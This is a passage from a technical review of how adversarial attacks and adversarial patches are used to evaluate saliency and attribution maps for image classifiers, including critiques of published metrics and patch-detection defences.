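The interpretability score measures how much of the perturbation lies in a salient region. A mask $B$ is 1 where the map exceeds a threshold $\nu$ and 0 elsewhere, and

$$\text{IS}(\delta) = \frac{\|B\odot\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

A score of 1 means the whole perturbation is inside the region. Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of map. With class activation maps, the average score over 500 ImageNet examples was 0.65 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.77 for StrAttack.

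These numbers look high, but so does the score of a perturbation with no aim at all. Suppose that an attack changes all $n$ values by the same amount $a$, and that the region covers a share $q$ of the image. Then

$$\text{IS} = \frac{\sqrt{q\,n\,a^2}}{\sqrt{n\,a^2}} = \sqrt{q}.$$

| Threshold | Share of the image in the region | Score of a uniform perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | 70% | 0.84 |
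| 50th percentile | 50% | 0.71 |
| 70th percentile | 30% | 0.55 |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 0.32 |

Xu and colleagues do not give the threshold they used to compute the scores of 0.65 and 0.77. If the region covered 30% of each image, both attacks scored higher than a uniform perturbation, which would score 0.55. If it covered 42%, Carlini and Wagner's attack did no better than a uniform perturbation, and if it covered 59%, neither did StrAttack.

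Squaring the score makes it easier to interpret, because the squared scores inside and outside the region add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack scores 0.65, which means that about 42% of the perturbation's squared size is inside the region. It would score about 0.76 outside the region, so by this measure it matches the unimportant part of the image better than the important part. StrAttack would score about 0.64 outside the region. These conversions are approximate because the published scores are averages over many images.

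Squaring also gives very sparse attacks the same chance level as dense ones. Without squaring, an attack that changes one random pixel scores 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, for an average of $q$. For a region of 30%, that is a chance level of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for an attack that changes every pixel. The average squared score is $q$ in both cases.

Using adversarial saliency maps, Xu and colleagues plotted the score for thresholds from the 30th to the 90th percentile. StrAttack scored best. They concede that the improvement doesn't look significant, but argue that it matters because StrAttack changes so few pixels. For ImageNet, they simplified the map by replacing the sum over all the other classes with the slope of the true label. A pixel value then counts only if its slope is positive for the target label and negative for the true label.

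That condition makes it hard to tell how large the region was. If the two signs were independent and equally likely, three quarters of the saliency values would be exactly zero. Every threshold up to the 75th percentile would then select the same quarter of the image, and the uniform score would stay at 0.50 instead of falling from 0.84 as the percentiles suggest. Real slopes are unlikely to be independent, so $q$ has to be measured for each map.

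Later papers use the score in the same way. In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025) compared their group-wise attack with five other attacks at thresholds from the 50th to the 90th percentile. Their attack scored higher than the other group-wise attacks, especially at high thresholds, and they conclude that it concentrates on the most salient regions. Their printed definition of the map keeps a value if either of the two sign conditions holds. This may be a misprint, because it would allow negative saliencies and they describe the map as non-negative. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) likewise treat a higher score as a sign that an attack is more explainable. Neither paper gives the score of a uniform perturbation.

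### Removing parts of a perturbation

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the small, scattered changes in Carlini and Wagner's attack matter. They kept only its largest changes, so that it altered as few values as StrAttack. Only 6.7% of the examples still fooled the classifier.

Carlini and Wagner's attack usually leaves its images just across the class boundary, so losing even 1% of the effect can make it fail. The test therefore shows that the discarded changes contributed something, but it doesn't show that the attack needs nearly the whole image or that it couldn't have succeeded in another way.

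A follow-up by many of the same researchers supplies the missing comparison. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divided each image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels. They removed the perturbation $\delta_i$ from one square at a time and recorded how far each of two logits moved back:

$$d^{\,y}_i = Z_y(x'-\delta_i) - Z_y(x'), \qquad d^{\,y'}_i = Z_{y'}(x') - Z_{y'}(x'-\delta_i).$$

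The first number is how much the true label recovers, and the second is how much the target label loses. Their sum, $s_i$, is the square's sensitivity. Negative values are set to a tiny positive constant.

Xu and colleagues then discarded the least sensitive squares, up to 30% of the total sensitivity, and ran each attack again on the rest. This time the attack could adjust the remaining changes to make up for the lost ones. The results for a ResNet, over 5,000 images, were:

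| Attack | Values changed, original | Values changed, rerun | $\ell_2$ norm, original | $\ell_2$ norm, rerun | Success rate, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 96.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 100% |
| StrAttack | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time while changing 8% of the values, and its $\ell_2$ norm rose by only 4%. It changed fewer values than the original StrAttack and had a much smaller $\ell_2$ norm. The attack therefore doesn't need to change most of the pixels it normally changes. It changes them because a small change adds little to its penalty, so a perturbation's location is a poor guide to which pixels the attack needs.

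### Activation promotion and suppression

To separate an attack's effects on the true and target labels, Xu and colleagues compute for each square

$$r_i = \log_2\frac{d^{\,y'}_i}{d^{\,y}_i}.$$

If removing the perturbation from a square lowers the target's logit by 2 and raises the true label's by 0.5, the sensitivity is 2.5 and $r_i = \log_2 4 = 2$. The perturbation in a square mainly promotes the target label if $r_i$ is above 1, mainly suppresses the true label if $r_i$ is below −1, and does both if $r_i$ is in between.

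In their examples, attacks suppress the original label and promote the target label in different places. One attack changes the label of a Japanese spaniel to "bullfrog". The squares that suppress "Japanese spaniel" lie on the dog's face, where the clean image's class activation map has its evidence for the dog. The squares that promote "bullfrog" lie where the attacked image's map shows the face of a bullfrog. When the two maps overlap, the same squares tend to have both effects. The promoting squares moved when the target label for the same photograph was changed to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer".

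An interpretability score depends on which label's map supplies the region, because a perturbation that mainly promotes the target label can miss the true label's region almost completely and still fall on the target's. Xu and colleagues computed the score for both the true label on the clean image and the target label on the attacked image. They used the top 30% of each map, so a perturbation spread evenly over the image would score 0.55. They compared class activation maps with Grad-CAM++ and with RISE, which estimates importance from the model's output on randomly masked copies of the image, and found that the choice of method made little difference. StrAttack scored highest and iterated FGSM lowest.

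A further experiment suggests that a high score doesn't mean an attack is effective. Xu and colleagues forced StrAttack to change only pixels in the true label's salient region, which guarantees a score of 1 for that region. In their example, where the attack turns "flatworm" into "knot", the peak distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the original perturbation had mostly been promoting "knot", and the evidence for "knot" was outside that region. This is only one image, but the small area alone can't explain the extra distortion, since Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 8% of the values when it could use the sensitive squares.

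### How the attacker's constraint determines the score

A linear model shows why these scores rank attacks as they do. Take a four-pixel image, and suppose the target label's score minus the true label's score has slopes of 4, 2, 1 and 1 in the four pixels. The true label leads by 2.2, so the sum of an attack's pixel changes, weighted by these slopes, must be at least 2.2. The gradient map ranks the first pixel highest. If the salient region is that pixel alone, $q$ is 0.25.

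| Attack | Changes to the four pixels | $\ell_2$ norm | Largest change | Score | Average score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest $\ell_2$ norm | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Sign attack | 0.275 each | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One pixel | 0.55, 0, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

All three attacks reach the boundary, and an arbitrarily small extra push takes them across. Each is the best possible under its own limit: the lowest $\ell_2$ norm, the smallest maximum change or the fewest changed pixels. They all use the same model and gradient, and the attackers know equally well which pixel matters most. The scores range from 0.50 to 1.00 only because the limits differ.

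The sign attack would score 0.50 for any one-pixel region and any non-zero slopes, so its score contains no information about the model or the map. Iterated FGSM's perturbations are not perfectly uniform, but they are close enough to explain why it came last in the 2019 comparison. Xu and colleagues give the same reason.

The score of 0.85 measures how concentrated the model's gradient is, because the smallest-norm attack is proportional to the slopes and so scores $4/\sqrt{22}$. But the comparison is circular. The map and the attack both come from the gradient, so they would agree even if the gradient explained the decision badly. Someone could equally take the perturbation as the truth and use the same score to grade the map.

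Training also affects the concentration. Adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to explain why such networks have sparse gradient maps. If training reduced the slopes to 4, 0, 0 and 0, the smallest-norm attack would score 1 even if the attacker's method stayed the same.

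A similar circularity affects the correlations Xu and colleagues report between a square's sensitivity and the size of the perturbation there. The correlation was strongest for StrAttack and weakest for iterated FGSM. In a linear model, removing part of a smallest-norm attack shifts the logits in proportion to the squared size of that part, so sensitivity and size would rank the squares in the same order. With a sign attack, the size is the same in every square, so it can't predict sensitivity.

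GSE, Sadiku and colleagues' attack, starts by choosing pixels on much the same basis as the adversarial saliency map used to grade it. Its first step computes the gradient of the loss and keeps only the large values. If the model is confident in the true label, that gradient is nearly the true label's slope minus the target label's slope. The adversarial saliency map is the product of the same two slopes. GSE's high interpretability score therefore confirms that the method does what its designers intended, but is little evidence that the chosen pixels are meaningful to a person.

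The last column of the table suggests a fairer baseline. Shuffling an attack's changes among the pixels keeps their sizes but randomizes their locations, which gives each attack its own chance level. The smallest-norm attack scores twice its shuffled average, the one-pixel attack scores four times its average, and the sign attack scores exactly its average. For a group-wise attack, the shuffle should move whole groups. This control separates the effect of where an attack changes pixels from the effect of how few it changes, but it doesn't test whether the saliency map is correct.

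The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the changes. Reversing the smallest-norm attack gives changes of −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which make the classifier more confident in the true label, but the interpretability score is still 0.85. Reporting the score only for successful attacks avoids this extreme case, but some of the changes inside the region may still work against the attack.

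### Whether other models see the target

One way to avoid the circularity is to judge a perturbation with a model that wasn't used to compute it. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, did this for a different score. They attacked encoders such as CLIP, which convert images and texts into vectors and give matching pairs similar vectors. The attacker changes an image until its vector is close to that of a chosen target word. Researchers often cite this similarity as evidence that the image now contains the target concept, even though the attack works by increasing it.

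Yang and Zhou's main judge was a ResNet-50 trained separately on ImageNet labels. Its evidence for a class $a$ is the margin $m_a$, the logit for $a$ minus a kind of average over the other classes. For each attacked image they computed

$$S_a = \big[m_a(x') - m_a(x)\big] - \operatorname*{mean}_{a'}\big[m_{a'}(x') - m_{a'}(x)\big],$$

where $a'$ runs over 16 randomly chosen other classes. Subtracting the average removes any general disturbance that raises the margins of many classes at once. To calibrate the scale, they blended clean images half and half with real pictures of the target, which gave an evidence level of 5.37.

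They tested six encoders, four of them adversarially trained. The results below are for the largest perturbation limit, 64/255, which is a quarter of each pixel's range. Each row covers 300 image-target pairs.

| Attacked encoder | Similarity to the target | Evidence in ResNet-50 | Target among ResNet-50's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE (adversarially trained) | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
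| TeCoA (adversarially trained) | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |
| PMG (adversarially trained) | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TRADES (adversarially trained) | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |

The attack on CLIP achieved the highest similarity, but the ResNet detected almost no evidence of the target. Across the six encoders, the rank correlation between similarity and evidence was 0.03. Within a single adversarially trained encoder, images with a larger gain in similarity tended to show more evidence, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51, but within CLIP the correlation was between −0.04 and 0. The similarity score can therefore help rank images attacked through the same adversarially trained encoder, but not compare encoders.

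No average reached the calibration level of 5.37, but the best results exceeded the 4.65 from a repeat calibration. Yang and Zhou do not settle whether those attacks recovered the target to a useful degree. The judges were models, so people may not be able to see the evidence they found.

Optimising harder mostly made the score less informative. When Yang and Zhou replaced their 20-step attack with 100 steps of PGD, similarity rose in all six combinations of encoder and perturbation limit they tried, while evidence fell in five of them. For CLIP at the largest limit, similarity rose from 0.49 to 0.63 and evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

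Yang and Zhou did not test saliency maps, and attackers do not directly maximise the interpretability score. The closest available check is a transfer test in the 2018 StrAttack paper. Xu and colleagues computed 1,000 targeted attacks on Inception V3 and counted how often six other networks ranked the target label among their top five.

| Network | Iterated FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | StrAttack |
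|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V2 | 27% | 25% | 28% |
| Inception V4 | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| ResNet50 | 27% | 23% | 25% |
| ResNet152 | 19% | 23% | 25% |
| DenseNet121 | 16% | 15% | 26% |
| DenseNet161 | 19% | 15% | 25% |

StrAttack, which has the highest interpretability score, transferred best to five of the six networks. But iterated FGSM, which has the lowest score, beat Carlini and Wagner's attack on four of them. The perturbations also differed in strength. On ImageNet with random targets, the average $\ell_2$ norm was 2.20 for iterated FGSM, 1.06 for StrAttack and 0.68 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A proper test would match the attacks for strength and sparsity, then check whether those with higher interpretability scores produce more evidence for the target in models the attacker never used.

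## Adversarial patches as a known cause of a wrong decision

Unlike a perturbation that covers the whole image, an adversarial patch changes only one small area, so whatever changed the model's answer must lie there. A good attribution map for the wrong label should therefore highlight the patch. The patch's location is the cleanest ground truth that an attack can provide, but it shows what changed the model's answer, while most attribution maps explain the answer itself.

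### What a patch proves

With Integrated Gradients, the patch's share of the credit depends on the baseline. Pixels that match the baseline get no credit, so if the baseline is the original image, the patch gets all of it. With the usual black baseline, pixels outside the patch can get credit too. Suppose the target label's logit is 2 for a black image, 5 for the original and 20 for the attacked image. The patch accounts for the whole rise from 5 to 20, but the attributions from a black baseline sum to 18, and some of that may belong to pixels outside the patch.

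The patch's effect may also depend on its surroundings. For example, a classifier's "toaster" score might rise by 10 only when an image contains both a certain patch and a kitchen worktop. Pasting the patch onto a photograph of a worktop would cause the entire rise, but removing the worktop would undo all of it. Shapley values would give 5 points to each. An attribution map that puts half of its total on the worktop then reflects the model correctly, even though the attacker changed nothing outside the patch.

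Real patches can depend heavily on their surroundings. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) computed patches that covered about 2% of an image, each for a single photograph and position. When they moved such a patch by one pixel, the classifier Inception V3 returned to the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed on other photographs unless a border from the original photograph was copied along with it.

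Patches trained on many photographs and positions are less fragile, but how well they work still depends on the photograph. The table gives the average score of the target label for three of Karmon and colleagues' patches.

| True class of the photograph | "Baseball" patch | "Tree frog" patch | "Volcano" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Brown bear | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
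| Hatchet | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Academic gown | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

This variation doesn't prove that the patch and its surroundings interact, because a patch could add the same amount to the target's logit in every photograph and still fail wherever the evidence for the true label is stronger. In an example from *Vax-a-Net* (2020), a patch makes a classifier label a great white shark as a wallaby. Grad-CAM's map of the evidence for "wallaby" marks the patch, and its map for "great white shark" marks the part of the shark still visible, so neither map alone explains the decision.

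A patch's effect also depends on its position. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches at positions all over ImageNet photographs. One patch, which covered 5% of the image, made ResNet-50 misclassify 39% of the photographs when placed at random and 46% when placed on the main object. For 84% of the photographs, at least one position caused a misclassification.

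These percentages count any wrong label, not only the patch's target, so the patch is a weaker ground truth. A patch on a dog's face may hide the dog, so that the model predicts "sofa" because of the sofa behind it. The patch caused that error, but a map for "sofa" should highlight the sofa. Consistent with this, Subramanya and colleagues found that on VGG19, Grad-CAM put 76.3% of its total attribution inside ordinary patches with a randomly chosen target label, but only 50.9% inside patches that could cause any error. A random target makes a better test because the photograph is unlikely to already contain much evidence for it.

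### Impact Score and Impact Coverage

*Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (Lin, Shafiee and colleagues, 2019) used patches to compare four attribution methods on a ResNet-50: LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), Expected Gradients (which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines) and GSInquire. Each method marked a critical region in each of 410 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

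Their Impact Score tests the region by removing it. If the network gives label $y_i$ with confidence $z_i$ before the removal, and $y'_i$ with confidence $z'_i$ afterwards, the score over $n$ images is

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y'_i \neq y_i \ \text{ or } \ z'_i \le 0.5\,z_i\,\big].$$

An image counts if the label changes or the confidence falls by at least half. A strict version counts only changed labels. On the photographs without patches, the results were:

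| | LIME | SHAP | Expected Gradients | GSInquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Score | 38.1% | 44.2% | 51.2% | 76.1% |
| Strict Impact Score | 35.1% | 40.2% | 47.8% | 50.7% |

GSInquire leads Expected Gradients by 25 percentage points on the ordinary score but by only three, or about 12 photographs, on the strict one. Most of the 25-point lead comes from photographs where removing the region at least halved the network's confidence without changing the label.

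The Impact Score needs no ground truth. For the second measure, Impact Coverage, Lin and colleagues pasted Brown and colleagues' patches onto the photographs at random positions and angles. They kept the images that received the target label, and computed the average IoU between the critical region $c_i$ and the patch $a_i$:

$$I_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i\cap c_i|}{|a_i\cup c_i|}.$$

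| Patch scale | LIME | SHAP | Expected Gradients | GSInquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64% | 3.53% | 2.57% | 13.90% |
| 0.4 | 1.53% | 3.33% | 2.31% | 19.24% |
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 3.08% | 2.09% | 20.02% |
| 0.6 | 0.37% | 3.04% | 1.88% | 19.09% |
| 0.7 | 0.41% | 2.87% | 1.80% | 17.29% |

GSInquire, the method that scored best, came from the group that ran the comparison. Lin and colleagues cite a paper by Wong, Shafiee and two others for the method, and Wong and Shafiee also co-wrote the comparison. All six of its authors list the company DarwinAI as an affiliation. The group chose the metrics, the competing methods and the settings, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

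Lin and colleagues don't report the size of the critical regions, which matters because a larger region is more likely to change the decision when removed and can also cover more of the patch. They did not remove random regions of the same size as a control.

Even without the sizes, the scores for SHAP and Expected Gradients look much more like those of randomly placed regions than those of regions inside the patch, because they barely change with the size of the patch. If the scale is the patch's width as a fraction of the image's width, a square patch covers 9% of the image at the smallest scale and 49% at the largest. A randomly placed region that covers 3% of the image would then have an average IoU of about 2.3% with the smallest patch and 2.9% with the largest. If the same region were always inside the patch, its IoU would drop from 33% with the smallest patch to 6% with the largest.

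At the smallest patch scale, GSInquire did better than chance, whatever the size of its regions. It scored an IoU of 13.9%, while even a region covering the whole image would score only 9%. At the largest scale, however, a random region covering about a fifth of the image would match GSInquire's 17.3%.

As the patch grew from the smallest scale to the largest, the coverage of Expected Gradients fell from 2.6% to 1.8%, but its Impact Score rose from 36.0% to 42.8%. Evidently, removing a region that barely overlaps the patch can change the decision quite often, either because damaging a small part of the patch is enough or because the surroundings matter.

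The published Impact Scores for patched images contain an error. The strict score is higher than the ordinary one in nearly every case, such as 68.0% against 66.9% for GSInquire at the smallest scale. This is impossible because every image that counts toward the strict score also counts toward the ordinary one. Lin and colleagues may have swapped the columns. The two scores differ by at most 1.3 points, so the error doesn't change the ranking of GSInquire and LIME.

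### Giving every map the same area

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) controlled for region size in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. For a patch of $k$ pixels, they take the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of each map and compute their IoU with the patch. Marking more of the image can't raise a map's score, and a perfect match scores 1.

With equal areas, the IoU depends only on the share $p$ of the top pixels that lie inside the patch. The two sets have $pk$ pixels in common and cover $2k - pk$ pixels together, so

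$$\text{IoU} = \frac{pk}{2k-pk} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

| Share of top pixels inside the patch | IoU |
|---|---|
| 8.2% (chance level for an 8.2% patch) | 0.043 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A patch that covers 8.2% of the image contains, on average, 8.2% of randomly chosen pixels, so the chance-level IoU is $0.082/1.918$, or about 0.043. Partial overlap gets a low score, since a map with half of its top pixels in the patch has an IoU of only a third.

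Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on eight datasets. They measured coverage on the three datasets with large images (ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365), using a ResNet18 and 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on whole segments of an image, clearly had the best coverage on all three.

The two methods also produce the coarsest maps. A patch is a compact block, and so are the bright areas in their maps, while methods based on pixel gradients tend to produce scattered dots. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this difference in granularity explains why the two kinds of method did well on different metrics. The difference also means that an accurate map can score poorly on coverage. If only half of a patch's pixels affect the target score, a precise map may rank those pixels first and pixels elsewhere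 in the image next. Its IoU would be 0.33, while a blurry map that filled the patch would score 1.

For each attribution method, Gevaert and colleagues ranked the images by each metric and calculated how well the rankings matched. Coverage had low correlations with the other metrics, most of which remove pixels from the clean image in the order given by the map and record how the output changes. Correlations were also low between most other pairs of different metrics. So a method that finds the patch in an image doesn't necessarily explain the clean version of that image well.

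In a closer comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values, on most of the selected metrics, but DeepSHAP was much better at finding a small set of pixels whose removal changes the prediction. A method that is good at finding a patch may not be good at finding the pixels behind an ordinary decision, and vice versa.

However, Gevaert and colleagues found that coverage ranked the 14 methods most consistently from one image to the next. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. A few images are therefore enough to establish a ranking with coverage, but a metric that always favoured coarse maps would be just as consistent.

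### Patches that should be ignored

Adversarial patches are often colourful and full of sharp edges, so a method that highlights whatever stands out could pass a coverage test without explaining the decision. One control is to paste in something equally conspicuous that doesn't affect the decision. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) compares patches before and after the adversarial changes. The unaltered patches left the Grad-CAM maps as they were, but when the adversarial versions were used, most of the highlighting fell on them. Grad-CAM was therefore responding to more than the presence of a pasted picture.

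In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) built a stricter version of this control. They replaced the photograph with random noise, which removes most of the surrounding evidence, and added two patches. One patch raised the score of a class $a$. The other, the null patch, raised the score of a different class but left the score of $a$ almost unchanged, whether or not the first patch was present. A map for $a$ should not highlight the null patch.

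| Method | Attribution to the null patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

Each number is an average over 1,000 generated images. Khakzar and colleagues define the score as the null patch's share of the total attribution, but FullGrad's score of 1.00 makes more sense as the ratio of the two patches' attributions, which would mean they were equal. They explain Grad-CAM's remaining 0.135 by the low resolution of its maps.

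Another test used images with a single patch, which supported $a$ but not a second class $b$. Only Grad-CAM produced clearly different maps for the two classes. The correlation between the patch's prominence in the maps for $a$ and $b$ was 0.05 for Grad-CAM, 0.68 for plain gradients and 0.98 for Guided Backpropagation. A method with a high correlation highlights the patch whichever class the map is for, so highlighting an adversarial patch is little evidence that the method can explain the wrong label.

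The noise background gives Khakzar and colleagues better control than a photograph would, but noise is very different from anything in the network's training data. They also had difficulty satisfying all the conditions on the patches at once, so "no effect" is only approximately true. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, put the known cause in the dataset instead.

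### Patches that Grad-CAM missed

Grad-CAM did well in all of these tests, but nobody had designed the patches to mislead it. Subramanya and colleagues compared ordinary patches with patches designed to cause the target label without showing up in that label's Grad-CAM map. Each patch covered 8.2% of the image. GAIN is a VGG19 network trained with object outlines to improve its Grad-CAM maps.

| Network | Share of map in ordinary patch | Ordinary patch: target label reached | Share of map in evasive patch | Evasive patch: target label reached |
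|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 99.98% | 6.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 100.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 99.9% | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.9% | 94.3% | 3.2% | 94.7% |

A uniform map, which contains no information about the decision, would put 8.2% of its total in the patch. Grad-CAM put less than that in the patch on three of the four networks. The failed attacks can't explain such low shares. If the VGG19 average covers all 50,000 images, and the maps for the 22% of attacks that failed had nothing in the patch, the average for the successful attacks would still be at most $6.8/0.779$, or 8.7%.

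However, a uniform map is a high baseline for patches in a corner, because Grad-CAM usually highlights objects near the centre of a photograph. The corner may have held much less than 8.2% of the map before the attack. If so, the evasive patch still increased the corner's share. The clean image's map for the same target label would show whether it did.

Subramanya and colleagues infer that Grad-CAM doesn't reliably show the true cause of a prediction. They argue that only the patch changed, so the cause of the wrong label must be inside it, and a reliable method should highlight at least some of its pixels. Their argument holds if the map should explain why the label changed. If the map should instead show what supports the target label in the attacked image, the surroundings could legitimately receive some credit, though hardly more than 90% of it when the target label was chosen at random.

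ResNet-34 has the structure that CAM requires, so before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the scores of the last layer's cells add up exactly to the target's logit, apart from a constant. The map therefore correctly shows which cells supplied the evidence. The error comes from assuming that a cell's evidence lies at the matching position in the image. Each cell draws on a large part of the image, so a patch can affect the logit through cells elsewhere on the map.

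Patches designed against Grad-CAM also lower the share of attribution that the occlusion test places in the patch. This test slides a small black box over the image and records how far the target score drops. On GAIN, the share was 80.4% for ordinary patches and 31.6% for patches designed against Grad-CAM. Subramanya and colleagues take this as evidence that the latter are hidden from other methods too. But 31.6% is still nearly four times the share in a uniform map, so occlusion partly found the patch. The share outside the patch may reflect a real dependence on the surroundings, because occlusion measures how the score responds when the input changes. The box, at 11 by 11 pixels, also hides only 3% of the patch at a time, which may leave enough of the patch visible to keep the target score high.

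One reply to Subramanya and colleagues is that a coarse map may fail only on inputs designed to fool it. Grad-CAM found the ordinary patches easily, and a method can be a good guide to everyday errors even if an attacker who knows about it can defeat it. This weakness matters more to someone investigating a possible attack, where the attacker chooses the input, than to someone studying why a model misclassifies photographs.

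The reply is mostly right about Grad-CAM, but Subramanya and colleagues' own data contain exceptions. They trained one ordinary patch for each of the 20 classes in Pascal VOC and tested it on new photographs. On average, about 70% of Grad-CAM's total fell inside the patch. For the "bus" patch the share was 0.0%, although the patch produced the label "bus" 92.6% of the time. For the "plant" patch it was 1.1%, with a success rate of 98.7%. They had not designed either patch to be hard to find. These failures don't show in the average, so a test needs to report results for each target label.

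Gradient-based maps can miss ordinary patches almost entirely. Karmon and colleagues took images with a patch in the bottom right corner and made small gradient steps over the whole image until the original label returned or the target label disappeared. They summed the step sizes at each pixel and looked for the most active window of 42 by 42 pixels, the same size as the patch. This window overlapped the patch in only 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the type of patch, the direction of the steps and how they scored the windows.

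Six of the eight results were below the chance level of about 2.7%. Along each side of the image, 42 of the 258 possible positions give some overlap with the corner, so the chance level is $(42/258)^2 \approx 0.027$. In one example, a classifier labelled a sports car as an iPod, and the corrective steps strengthened the car's features while barely changing the patch. Karmon and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't identify the patch as the source of the error. But their maps show where small changes most easily correct the label, which need not be the region that caused the error.

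### Locating patches with saliency maps

Several defences depend on finding the patch with a saliency map, so their results are a practical test of how often this works. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) uses SmoothGrad to find the patch. It blurs the map before drawing a box around the highest point, because a single bright pixel on a harmless object could mislead the search. It then copies the contents of the box into an unimportant area of each of two other images. If both images get the same label as the suspicious one, the defence reports an attack.

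On four datasets, with patches covering 5% to 7% of the image, this procedure detected 95.9% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.3% of clean ones. The lowest detection rate was 69.1%, for the smallest patches on a set of celebrity faces. In a direct comparison, Jujutsu had a detection rate of 96.9%, against 73.0% for SentiNet, an earlier defence that also uses saliency maps.

The map only has to be roughly right for this to work. The box covers about 20% of the image, so its IoU with the patch can't exceed 0.35 even when it contains the whole patch. A box of that size placed at random would contain an entire 5% patch about 8% of the time. The maps clearly did much better than that, because the copied contents usually changed the labels of the other images. Copying the contents onto other images also tests cause directly, which the saliency map alone doesn't do. *Revisiting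 Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) measures location separately, by the average IoU between the area a defence marks and the true patch.

Jujutsu did worse in the evaluation of a rival defence called Jedi. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jujutsu detected 65% of patches in that evaluation and Jedi detected 90%. Instead of using saliency, Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how irregular the pixels are. Each defence did best in its own designers' evaluation, as GSInquire did.

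*IAP* (2025) describes how attackers have also adapted, with patches that usually lie away from Grad-CAM's highest point and that often got past six defences, including Jujutsu and Jedi. A defence that assumes every effective patch is salient can miss patches like those Subramanya and colleagues demonstrated, which are effective but not salient.

Some newer defences compute the attribution map for a change or a conflict instead of for a class score. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents a defence for driving videos against patches that make an object detector miss objects. The defence compares the detector's output with its output half a second earlier. If the two differ too much, it uses guided backpropagation to find the pixels that contributed most to the difference and covers them. This map comes closer to isolating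 the patch's effect than a class-score map does, because the earlier frame approximates the scene without the patch.

The defence flagged 95% of frames with large patches but only 52% of those with smaller ones. It flags frames by comparing outputs, before it uses a saliency map, so the effect of covering the marked pixels is better evidence for the map. Covering them raised the detector's mean average precision, which is 1 for perfect detection, from 0.22 to 0.36 on attacked videos. The detector scored 0.46 on clean videos without the defence, so the covering recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy. Mu did not measure the overlap between the marked pixels and the patch.

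*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots controlled by a model that takes camera images and instructions. Without a defence, patches reduced the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA, to 10% or less in simulated tasks. The defence compares the arm position measured by the robot's joint sensors with the position indicated by the model's visual features. When the two disagree, it uses SmoothGrad to find the pixels responsible. Wang and colleagues report that the defence detected patches more accurately than existing defences and improved the robot's success under attack.

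Even this map highlights the real arm as well as the patch. The attacker never touched the arm's pixels, but they also affect the measured disagreement. Wang and colleagues use the joint sensors to exclude the arm before they decide what to mask. They could not have determined from the saliency map alone which of the two regions the attacker had changed.

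## Whether gradient-based maps can serve as ground truth

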